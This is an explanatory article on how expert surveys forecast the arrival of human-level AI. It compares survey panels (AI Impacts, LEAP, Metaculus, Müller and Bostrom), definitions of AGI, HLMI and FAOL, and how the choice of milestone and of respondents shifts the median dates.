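# Expert forecasts of human-level AI: how panels are chosen, what bar they are given, and how both shape the answer

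## What it means to ask experts when AI will reach human level

Since 1972, researchers have asked experts when machines will match humans in all areas. This milestone is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, although every survey uses its own definition. The date matters for policy because it determines how long regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems of such systems.

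Current expert forecasts are decades apart. The most recent from a regular panel is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert forecast is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The bar is high, requiring a commercially available system that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results, the researchers gave an even chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation can be automated only by 2098.

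Heads of AI companies expect AGI much sooner. In January 2025 they were saying two to five years, though their definition of AGI was unclear, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A year later, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, counted laboratory leaders among the forecasters who say one to four years. Both ranges correspond to roughly 2027 to 2030.

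### Three jobs for a group of experts

A group of experts can do three different jobs, and news reports tend to run them together.

In a one-off survey, an organiser draws up a list of people, sends them the same questions once and publishes the distribution of answers. AI Impacts uses this method. For its December 2024 round, it wrote to researchers who had published in six leading AI venues the year before, and it analysed 1,580 replies. The method reaches many people cheaply, but the set of respondents changes each time the survey is repeated. If the forecast date moves by five years, that may be because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers replied.

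A standing panel removes much of that doubt, since the organiser recruits members once and returns to the same people. LEAP has questioned its panel about once a month since the summer of 2025. In the first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a "technology of the century" such as electricity. It asked again nine months later. Among the 264 people who completed both waves, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average for superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts changed more, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one point and 11% lowering theirs by as much. A one-off survey cannot separate the increases from the decreases. However, a panel's members may drop out or grow used to the questions, and any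 slant in the original recruitment stays in every later wave.

A verifying panel judges whether an existing system meets a stated bar, rather than forecasting when one will, and its ruling has consequences. For example, two companies might have a contract under which one loses its rights to the other's technology once AGI exists, and they would want a third party to decide when that has happened. A mistaken ruling could transfer property, whereas a forecaster who is wrong by ten years loses some reputation at most. Unlike a survey, the panel therefore needs a rule on what counts as evidence, access to the system, a voting procedure and some protection from the parties who gain or lose by the result.

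The same people could sit on all three panels, but being good at one panel's task doesn't show that they would be good at another's. For example, someone who can judge whether a model does an accountant's work may have no particular insight into what models will do in 2045.

### Reading one forecast, and a thousand

In most of these surveys, respondents attach probabilities to dates, so that they can say how unsure they are. In a common format, they give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the milestone will have been reached.

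An invented respondent might give 2032, 2045 and 2110 as the years by which AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. This person would be surprised to see AGI by 2032 but can't rule it out, thinks it is as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2045, and leaves a 10% chance that it arrives after 2110 or never. They put a 40% chance on the 13 years before 2045 and another 40% on the 65 years after it, so it would be a mistake, though an easy one, to read 2045 as the year in which they expect AGI.

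Surveys usually report the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Suppose five people say human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2200. The median is 2045, but the mean is 2076, later than four of the five answers, because 2200 is so far from the rest. The same happens in real data. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and asked when a single broadly capable system could do 99% of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median answer for a 50% chance was 50 years and the mean was 106. The median can also include people who answer "never", because that answer can be ranked last but cannot be averaged.

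AI Impacts uses a slightly longer method to get its group date. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, then merge the curves into one for the whole group. The published 50% year is where the merged curve crosses 50%, and the same curve gives dates for other probabilities. For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task. Newspapers can report either year as "the" forecast, and a government that plans for unlikely but serious events has good reason to look at the earlier one.

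A median date doesn't show how much the answers vary. In the same 2023 survey, 80,000 Hours notes, some researchers gave answers within a few years and others gave answers hundreds of years away. The date may also depend on a condition. The 2023 survey asked respondents to assume that science would continue without disruption. LEAP's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% of 50%). Without this condition, the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving would be a little later than 2050.

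### From a lecture series to monthly panels

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie ran the first known poll on the subject, a small survey of people who attended a lecture series at University College London. Most of them, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, thought that something like human-level machine intelligence would take 50 years or more. Few polls followed in the next three decades. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted eleven more between 2006 and 2019, only four of which reached academic outlets. Baum, Goertzel and colleagues questioned 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI, most of whom expected human-level AI within the coming decades. In 2012 the philosophers Müller and Bostrom gathered 170 responses from several groups, including highly cited AI authors, a Greek AI association and people at AGI conferences. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*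 (2025, first published in 2016), started from a concern "in some quarters" that human-level machines might be only decades away. Their median respondent gave 2040 as the year by which the chance would reach 50%, for a lower bar than the one AI Impacts later used. Toby Walsh then put a similar question to AI authors, robotics specialists and 548 online readers of an article about a poker-playing program. The medians were 2065 and 2061 for the two expert groups and 2039 for the readers.

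The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run since 2016, brought larger panels. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The organisers kept most of the questions the same so that the dates could be compared. Between the 2016 and 2024 rounds, the year by which respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved from 2061 to 2042. Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019, but they altered many of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) records, so their dates are not fully comparable with the others. Publication has also been slow. The December 2024 results appeared in September 2026, and AI changed a great deal in those 21 months. LEAP's monthly waves partly solve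 this problem, because the Forecasting Research Institute can put a new question to its panel soon after the events that prompted it.

### Why AGI is harder to forecast than an election

An election forecaster knows what event to predict, because an election has a polling day, a rule for counting votes and an official who announces the result. AGI has none of these, and a written definition only partly makes up for it. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists by that definition, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% said nobody can build it. The sample is small (the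 22.3% are 23 people), so the exact shares deserve little weight. Still, respondents given the same definition disagreed about whether the event they were forecasting had already happened.

An election forecaster also has past cases to work from. To estimate whether a sitting president will win, one can start with how often sitting presidents have won before, then adjust for the economy and the polls. There are no earlier AGIs to count, so forecasters rely on trends in computing power, company investment and test scores. Sarma and colleagues think these trends have real predictive value. (They disclose that language models did the primary drafting of their report, with researchers directing, checking and revising it.) But extending a trend in computing power only gives an estimate of how much computing there will be in 2035. Respondents must judge for themselves whether that would lead to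 a machine that can do a lawyer's or a nurse's work, and they disagree about this. Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions explain some of the disagreement over dates, but that much of it remains when people share the same definition and information, even among people with similar training in the same organisation.

Forecasters of human-level AI lack feedback above all. A single result cannot show whether a forecaster who said "70%" was any good. That takes many such forecasts, and the forecaster is well calibrated if about seven in ten of the events happen. Weather forecasters get that check daily, and election forecasters get it every few years across hundreds of contests. Sarma and colleagues find no resolved forecasts of AGI dates to calibrate on. The people who told Michie "fifty years" could not learn until 2022 whether their estimate was too early.

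Survey designers have looked for substitutes for a track record. Gruetzemacher and colleagues added four questions about milestones that could plausibly arrive within three years, to gauge how good their respondents were at forecasting. Two concerned self-driving cars. Another, which they asked at only one of their two locations, was whether OpenAI's program would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. Such questions do separate careful forecasters from careless ones over the short run, but 80,000 Hours doubts that a good record on near-term political and economic events extends to something distant and without precedent. Choosing experts for their technical knowledge doesn't help much either, since a specialist in one family of algorithms may never have had to think about the pace of the whole field. Because no group has shown skill at forecasting human-level AI, a survey's design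 influences the result more than it would in a field with a long record.

The organiser of a survey first chooses the milestone, and changing it from "every task" to "every occupation" moved the AI Impacts date by 56 years. The organiser then decides who counts as an expert, gets those people to reply and, if the survey is to be repeated, keeps later rounds comparable with earlier ones. Even for the same milestone, the date can shift with the wording of the question and the method used to combine hundreds of answers into one year. If the organiser wants to know whether AGI has already arrived, someone must have the authority to decide, by a vote or some other rule. The people who sit on the panel or set its bar may stand to gain or lose money or reputation depending on the answer. Once some of the forecast dates have passed, the organiser can compare those forecasts with what happened and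 decide how far to trust the rest.

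## Defining the milestone: how the bar changes the date

In the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel forecast when AI would reach two milestones. One was a model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the other was AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an even chance of the software milestone by 2030 and of AGI by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 2028 and 2047. The same panel answered both questions in the same three-week wave, so the difference in the bar must account for most of the 20-year gap between the experts' dates.

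Definitions of AGI are easier to confuse than those two milestones, because several share a name or a phrase. They differ on which work counts, how skilled a human the machine must beat, how much of the work it must do, what it may cost, and whether people must already be using it.

### What a definition has to settle

The broadest definitions cover everything people do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reproduces AI Impacts' definition of HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The only exception is for aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI more narrowly, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out anything that nobody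 would pay for.

LEAP narrows the set of tasks further, to non-physical ones. How much this brings the date forward depends on which physical tasks a wider definition would have included, because some are harder than others. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave machines at least an even chance of being able to fold laundry within ten years. The survey's paper puts wiring a house on its long-range chart, alongside the work of a surgeon. A definition that includes all physical work can't be met until robots can do both jobs, however good the software becomes.

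Surveys differ on whether the machine must match an ordinary worker or beat an exceptional one. Müller and Bostrom asked about a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts specifies only "human workers", so one respondent may picture an average radiologist and another the best in the country. LEAP avoids this ambiguity by setting the bar at the 2025 performance of a 90th-percentile professional. Without the fixed year, the bar would rise as professionals learned to work with AI.

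A lower standard of quality can make the forecast date much earlier. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person roughly an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, at a quality the researchers call minimally sufficient.

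That is 20 years before the LEAP experts' median date, but the two results are compatible. It is much easier to draft a contract that a supervisor will accept than one that is better than what nine in ten lawyers would write. Mertens and colleagues also studied only tasks that a language model can address in text, and they extrapolated a recent trend to get their 2030 figure, whereas LEAP's experts could allow for the trend slowing down.

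Definitions also vary in the share of the work that a machine must be able to do, from "most" to "every". Suppose an occupation consists of ten tasks. Machines learn to do nine of them at a rate of one a year from 2027 to 2035, and the tenth only in 2060. They can do most of the tasks (six of ten) by 2032 and 90% by 2035, but they can't do every task until 2060. If the definition requires every task, the hardest one determines the date, and a forecaster who has not thought about it will answer too early.

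Even the same percentage can mean different things. *My AI Opinions*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post listing one writer's personal estimates, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50% chance of it by 2034. That definition allows one knowledge job in ten to remain entirely out of reach. LEAP applies its 90% to the tasks within each occupation, so its bar covers every mainly non-physical occupation but allows people to remain better at a tenth of the tasks in each.

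Some definitions limit cost. If a tax adviser charges $100 an hour, a system that does the same hour's work for $300 in computing costs would be too expensive for HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than people. It would meet LEAP's limit of five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. At $1,000 it would fail LEAP's test too, but could still count under the Charter or Müller and Bostrom's definition, neither of which mentions price.

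The last choice is whether to define the milestone by what machines could do or by what they are doing. AI Impacts tells its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and its questions about single tasks count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year. LEAP sets a somewhat higher bar, since its system must be commercially available, but neither requires anyone to have bought it.

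The time between a capable system and its wide use may be long. Astral Codex Ten separately estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, giving a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. The post notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being in use at most jobs. AI might spread faster if it can help with its own introduction, or slower if regulation delays it. A financial test of AGI, such as the $100 billion in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on, depends on adoption as well as capability.

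### Definitions made of tests

Phrases such as "most economically valuable work" leave room for argument, so some authors have replaced them with a list of tests. Metaculus, a website where the public submits forecasts, has two long-running questions of this kind.

The easier question asks when a developer will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation, and score 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns. It must also reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The harder question drops the word "weakly". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, score highly on exam questions in dozens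 of subjects and on programming problems, and assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one, with roughly 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates for such thresholds had fallen from 50 years to five as of 2025, even for thresholds that include robotics. But the robotics requirement is modest. A machine that can build one model car could still be unable to do a plumber's work, so the 2032 date is not a forecast of when machines will be able to do physical work in general.

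*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with a score from 0 to 100%. The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from decades of test results. Ten of the theory's broad abilities count for 10% each, including general knowledge, mathematical ability, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored just under 60%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

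The score shows which abilities a system lacks, which a single yes or no would not. Its weakness is that it does not test any actual work. The theory describes how abilities go together in people, and a person who scores high on all ten can usually learn a profession. Applying the score to a machine assumes that the same is true of machines. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, and a company that needs an accountant may care far more about reliable memory than about speech.

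The table compares the definitions. The years in the last column come from different groups at different times, so they differ not only because of the wording.

| Definition | What the system must do | Physical work | Cost limit | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform humans, with a high degree of autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Not excluded | None | None |
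| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Not excluded | None | 2040 (asked in 2012–13) |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Accomplish every task, unaided, better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than human workers | 2047 (2023 survey); 2042 (2024 survey) |
| FAOL, AI Impacts | Carry out any occupation better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than human workers | 2116 (2023 survey); 2098 (2024 survey) |
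| LEAP's AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its economically useful non-physical tasks | Excluded | At most 5 times the cost of human labour | 2050, if before 2100 (2026) |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test, a pronoun test, SAT mathematics and a video game, all with one system | None | None | August 2028 (July 2026) |
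| Metaculus, general AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test, exams in many subjects and programming problems, and assemble a model car | One task | None | October 2032 (July 2026) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Match a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities | Excluded | None | None |

Müller and Bostrom and AI Impacts both use the term HLMI, but Müller and Bostrom set a much lower bar, so comparing their dates can mislead. The dates were 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey and 2042 in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which makes expert opinion look almost unchanged over 12 years. In surveys using AI Impacts' own wording, the date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024.

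For LEAP, the main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the results gives the definition shown in the table, but a footnote describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote sets a higher human standard, the best person rather than the 90th percentile, but it is looser in that it sets no limit on cost and does not require success in every occupation. The post does not explain the difference. The 2050 date is probably based on the main text's version, which the post ties to the exact question that panelists answered. If panelists were instead thinking of the footnote's version, the date would be for a machine that beats the world's best, and it would be wrong to compare it with forecasts for a machine that beats a good professional.

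### One system judged by every definition

Suppose a company puts a new system on sale in 2031. It has no body. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it works without supervision and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on 93% of the non-physical tasks, although the best people in each field still do better work. It costs twice as much as the human it would replace. It passes for a person in conversation, does well in exams and can learn a new video game in an afternoon. But it forgets each project when it starts the next, so it fails at the remaining 7% of tasks, such as looking after a client whose affairs have developed over several years.

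| Definition | Has this system reached it? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Disputed | Whether non-physical work makes up most economically valuable work |
| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Disputed | Whether most professions are non-physical, and whether 93% of the tasks is enough to carry one out |
| AI Impacts' HLMI | No | It cannot do physical tasks and costs more than people |
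| AI Impacts' FAOL | No | It cannot replace an electrician and costs more than people |
| LEAP's AGI | Yes | 93% is above 90%, and twice the human cost is below five times |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Yes, once someone runs the tests | It can do all four |
| Metaculus, general AI | No | It cannot assemble the model car |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | No | With nothing for storing memories, it can score 90% at most |

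This system could take work from an accountant and do little for a hospital short of nurses, regardless of which rows are marked "yes" or "no". The disputed rows are the most likely to cause trouble in a contract, because both sides could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether "most" refers to wages, hours worked or the number of job titles.

Small changes to the system would alter some verdicts but not others. If it cost six times as much as a human, it would no longer count as AGI for LEAP, but no other row would change. If it had a robot arm that could assemble the model car, it would satisfy the harder Metaculus question. This would bring FAOL no closer in practice, because electricians, surgeons and truck drivers would still be better at their jobs than the system. Even without changes, the system would fail the definition in LEAP's footnote because the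 best people still outperform it.

### Every task or every occupation

In all those cases the definitions describe different achievements, so the dates should differ. More surprisingly, in the AI Impacts surveys, two descriptions of almost the same achievement produced dates more than half a century apart.

HLMI is defined by tasks and FAOL by occupations. In AI Impacts' wording, an occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when that is true of all occupations. Both definitions make the same exception for roles such as jury member, and respondents are told in both cases to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The table gives the 50% years from the four rounds, the first three from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and the last from Portfolio.

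| Survey round | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These dates come from merging all the respondents' answers into one curve, but merging alone does not explain why the FAOL dates are so distant. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, the median answers for FAOL were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The median answer for a 50% chance corresponds to 2116, which is 20 years earlier than the merged date but still 55 years after the HLMI date.

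The gap is odd because the forecasts put FAOL after HLMI, when it should arrive at the same time or earlier. An occupation is a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of a nurse's tasks, including deciding what to do next, so they can do the nurse's job. HLMI therefore implies FAOL. The reverse does not quite hold, because machines could take over every occupation and still be worse than people at something that is nobody's job.

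Because HLMI would guarantee FAOL, the chance that FAOL has arrived by any given year should be at least as high as the chance that HLMI has. In the 2023 survey, the chance of HLMI reached 50% in 2047. The chance of FAOL reached 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116, so in 2047 it was somewhere between 10% and 50%, when it should have been at least 50%.

No single respondent need have made this mistake. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the organisers asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL. In 2023 the HLMI question received 1,714 answers and the FAOL question 774. With groups that large and topics assigned at random, the FAOL group is unlikely to have contained more sceptics by chance, and even less likely to have done so in four rounds in a row. The question's wording or context must be changing the answers.

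Respondents to the 2023 survey put FAOL between three and four times as far away as HLMI. The 10% date was four years away for HLMI and 14 for FAOL, and the 50% date was 24 years away for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The respondents who answered about occupations therefore seem to have pictured a much slower process from the start, rather than just adding a decade or two for a few jobs that are hard to automate.

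### What could explain the gap

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says that its authors do not know what causes the gap. They list several possible causes, but their discussion of it reports no test that would distinguish between them. Portfolio reports that for the 2024 round, the authors still found the reason unclear and thought that differences in the definitions and questions might be part of it.

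Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question could allow for a war or an economic collapse, which would make their dates later. This probably explains only part of the gap. The two forecasts are already ten years apart at the 10% mark, so for disruption to explain the whole gap, the FAOL group would have needed to see a serious chance of it within the next 14 years.

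The two groups also differed in what they were asked first. The FAOL group estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to go and estimated a date for it, before giving a date for all occupations. The HLMI group was not asked these preliminary questions. Since the hardest case determines the date for "every", the FAOL group may have answered more carefully after thinking about it. But having one very difficult job in mind may also have pushed their answers too far into the future.

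The 2023 survey contains some evidence for the earlier HLMI date. AI Impacts asked respondents how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they began working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The check is rough because it covers one research area at a time and ignores acceleration, which most respondents said they had seen. It also provides little evidence about areas such as nursing or plumbing, in which AI researchers do not usually work.

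Respondents may also think of an occupation as more than its tasks. Someone can believe that a machine will be able to take a history, read a scan and write a prescription, but still doubt that it could be a doctor, because a doctor has to notice which of these a patient needs and take responsibility for the result. Noticing and deciding are tasks too, so the HLMI definition, read literally, includes them, but a person answering a long questionnaire may think of "every task" as a list of separate exercises.

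Finally, some people may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues, who were studying the definitions, describe FAOL as a milestone that requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the question asks when machines "could be built" to do the work. Busy respondents may have misread it the same way. Yet a delay in adoption is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which was 69 years in 2023. Astral Codex Ten gives about even odds that half of all knowledge work will move to machines within about ten years of the technology being ready. At that pace, adoption would leave nearly 60 years of the gap unexplained, unless the last jobs to change took several times as long as the first half.

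In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected the world to carry on much as before for several generations after AI could do everything better than people. He suspected that they had chosen not to think very hard about it. That may be unfair to individuals, none of whom gave both answers, but it is a reasonable criticism of the combined result. The survey provides no good reason to prefer either 2047 or 2116 as the view of AI researchers, so anyone who quotes 2047 should be able to say why they didn't choose 2116.

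In his reanalysis of the 2023 data, Adamczewski avoids choosing between the two questions by treating them as measures of one event. He suggests reporting a 20% chance that it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range hides the fact that the two groups gave incompatible answers, but unlike a single median, it doesn't give the impression that researchers agree on a year. Asking some people both questions in a future survey, or leaving out the list of occupations for half of the FAOL group, could help explain why the answers differ.

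### What people still dispute under one definition

Careful wording would remove only some of the disagreement about dates. LEAP's definition is the most detailed in use, with figures for the comparison, the share of tasks and the cost. Even so, the panel's experts give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether present methods can reach the bar at all. Sarma and colleagues separate this from disputes over how quickly AI will improve once it is close to human level and how quickly society will adopt it. Defining the milestone by what is feasible removes only the dispute about adoption.

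Astral Codex Ten gives the main arguments for earlier and later dates under one definition of AGI, AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. AGI could come sooner than the trend suggests if AI speeds up AI research, though nobody knows how much this would help if computing power were scarce. It could come later if current systems cannot keep learning as a job requires. Improvement might also be harder at the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to train on, or a shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress. Because of these uncertainties, the author gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045.

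Playtech reports that 52.4% of respondents to the Cybernews poll think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% think current methods might be enough, and 19.4% think they are enough. Forecasters who expect current methods to work can extend existing trends to get a date, but those who think a breakthrough is needed have no trend to extend and may reasonably give a date decades later for the same milestone.

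Some of that poll's disagreement over whether AGI already exists was probably about the definition. People can agree on what today's systems do and still disagree about whether it amounts to the "wide range" of intellectual tasks that the poll's definition requires. LEAP's 90% threshold is more exact, but applying it requires listing the tasks in each occupation and deciding how to count them.

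## Choosing who counts as an expert

By 31 October 2022, three groups had forecast nearly the same milestone, the harder of Metaculus's two definitions of AGI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the figures with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that Metaculus users gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, a group of experts by 2046 and a group of superforecasters by 2060. The Metaculus definition required a robot to assemble a model car, while the version given to the experts and superforecasters had a video game task instead. The robot requirement should have made the Metaculus date later, but it was the earliest of the three.

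Organisers choose a sampling frame, the list from which they draw respondents, and this choice determines whose forecast dates get published. No register of AGI experts exists, so organisers use lists made for other purposes, and the people on each list tend to have more in common than their expertise.

### The lists that organisers use

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. For the 2023 survey, the organisers collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers and found email addresses for 92% of them, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. With this rule, the organisers don't have to judge whose opinion is worth having, and another team could rebuild the list. But only 7.6% of the respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

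The choice of venues seems to matter little. AI Impacts recruited from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023, and the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. Widening the panel beyond machine learning also makes little difference. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the 2016 respondents' median date as 2057, only four to eight years before the dates Walsh got from AI and robotics specialists.

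An organiser who wants established names can rank researchers by citations instead. Citations build up over decades, so this favours older researchers, some of whom may be known for methods the field has left behind. Müller and Bostrom took the 100 most cited AI authors of all time from a Microsoft database and first had to remove those who had died. LEAP's organisers select their most-cited authors by age group, which keeps the oldest from crowding out the rest (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). There is little sign that eminence affects forecasts, though. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, neither citation count nor years in the field predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

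People at a conference on AGI have thought about the question, but few would attend if they believed AGI was centuries away. Two older polls that Müller and Bostrom describe suggest how much this can matter. In 2006, at a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, 123 participants were asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of their answers, 41% were "more than 50 years" and another 41% were "never". Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and colleagues surveyed 21 people at an AGI conference, who gave an even chance that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-level research by 2045. The 2006 question set a higher bar, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

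Surveying a professional society gives organisers a ready-made rule for who counts as an expert, and may reach people who no longer publish at the big conferences. Müller and Bostrom used the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. But its members come from one country. The society also controlled the addresses, so the two organisers had to post their request to a mailing list and could not tell who had answered.

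LEAP combines nominated experts from several fields. The argument for this is that the arrival of AGI depends on investment, energy supply and regulation as well as algorithms, and an economist may know more about investment and energy than a specialist in neural networks. The organiser must then decide, without a rule to follow, how many economists to include.

Superforecasters are the only group on these panels chosen for the accuracy of their past forecasts. Most of those on LEAP finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament tested them on short-run geopolitical questions, and their accuracy may not carry over to AGI.

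Self-selected forecasters, such as Metaculus users, cost almost nothing to survey and update their answers continuously. However, the organiser doesn't know who stayed away, and people who forecast AGI in their spare time probably find it more plausible than most. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, according to Hadshar. The superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% for the same years. The definitions differed, and ChatGPT came out between the two sets of forecasts. Still, the two groups nearly agree about 2100 and differ mainly about 2030 and 2050.

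Members of the public have given both earlier and later dates than experts. Walsh's online readers expected human-level AI to arrive more than 20 years earlier than his specialists did, while LEAP's public sample expects slower progress than its experts on most questions. Interest in the subject may explain more of these differences than lack of expertise does.

Leaders of AI companies expect AGI within a few years. They can see unreleased systems, and they decide how much to spend on the next ones. But they have money at stake, and there are too few of them to sample. They also usually make their forecasts in interviews and essays, where nobody asks for the years by which they think AGI is 10% and 90% likely. Of the three scenarios given to the LEAP expert panel, "rapid progress" is the closest to what these leaders describe. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the average LEAP expert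 gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like that scenario.

### Four groups with one questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four of these groups in 2012 and 2013, so their survey is useful for testing how much the choice of group changes the forecast date. The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of its members did no technical work, and many doubted large claims of easy progress. The second group came from two linked AGI conferences in Oxford. Its members mostly did technical work and were committed to returning AI research to general intelligence. The other two groups were the Greek society and the 100 most-cited authors.

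| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI society | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

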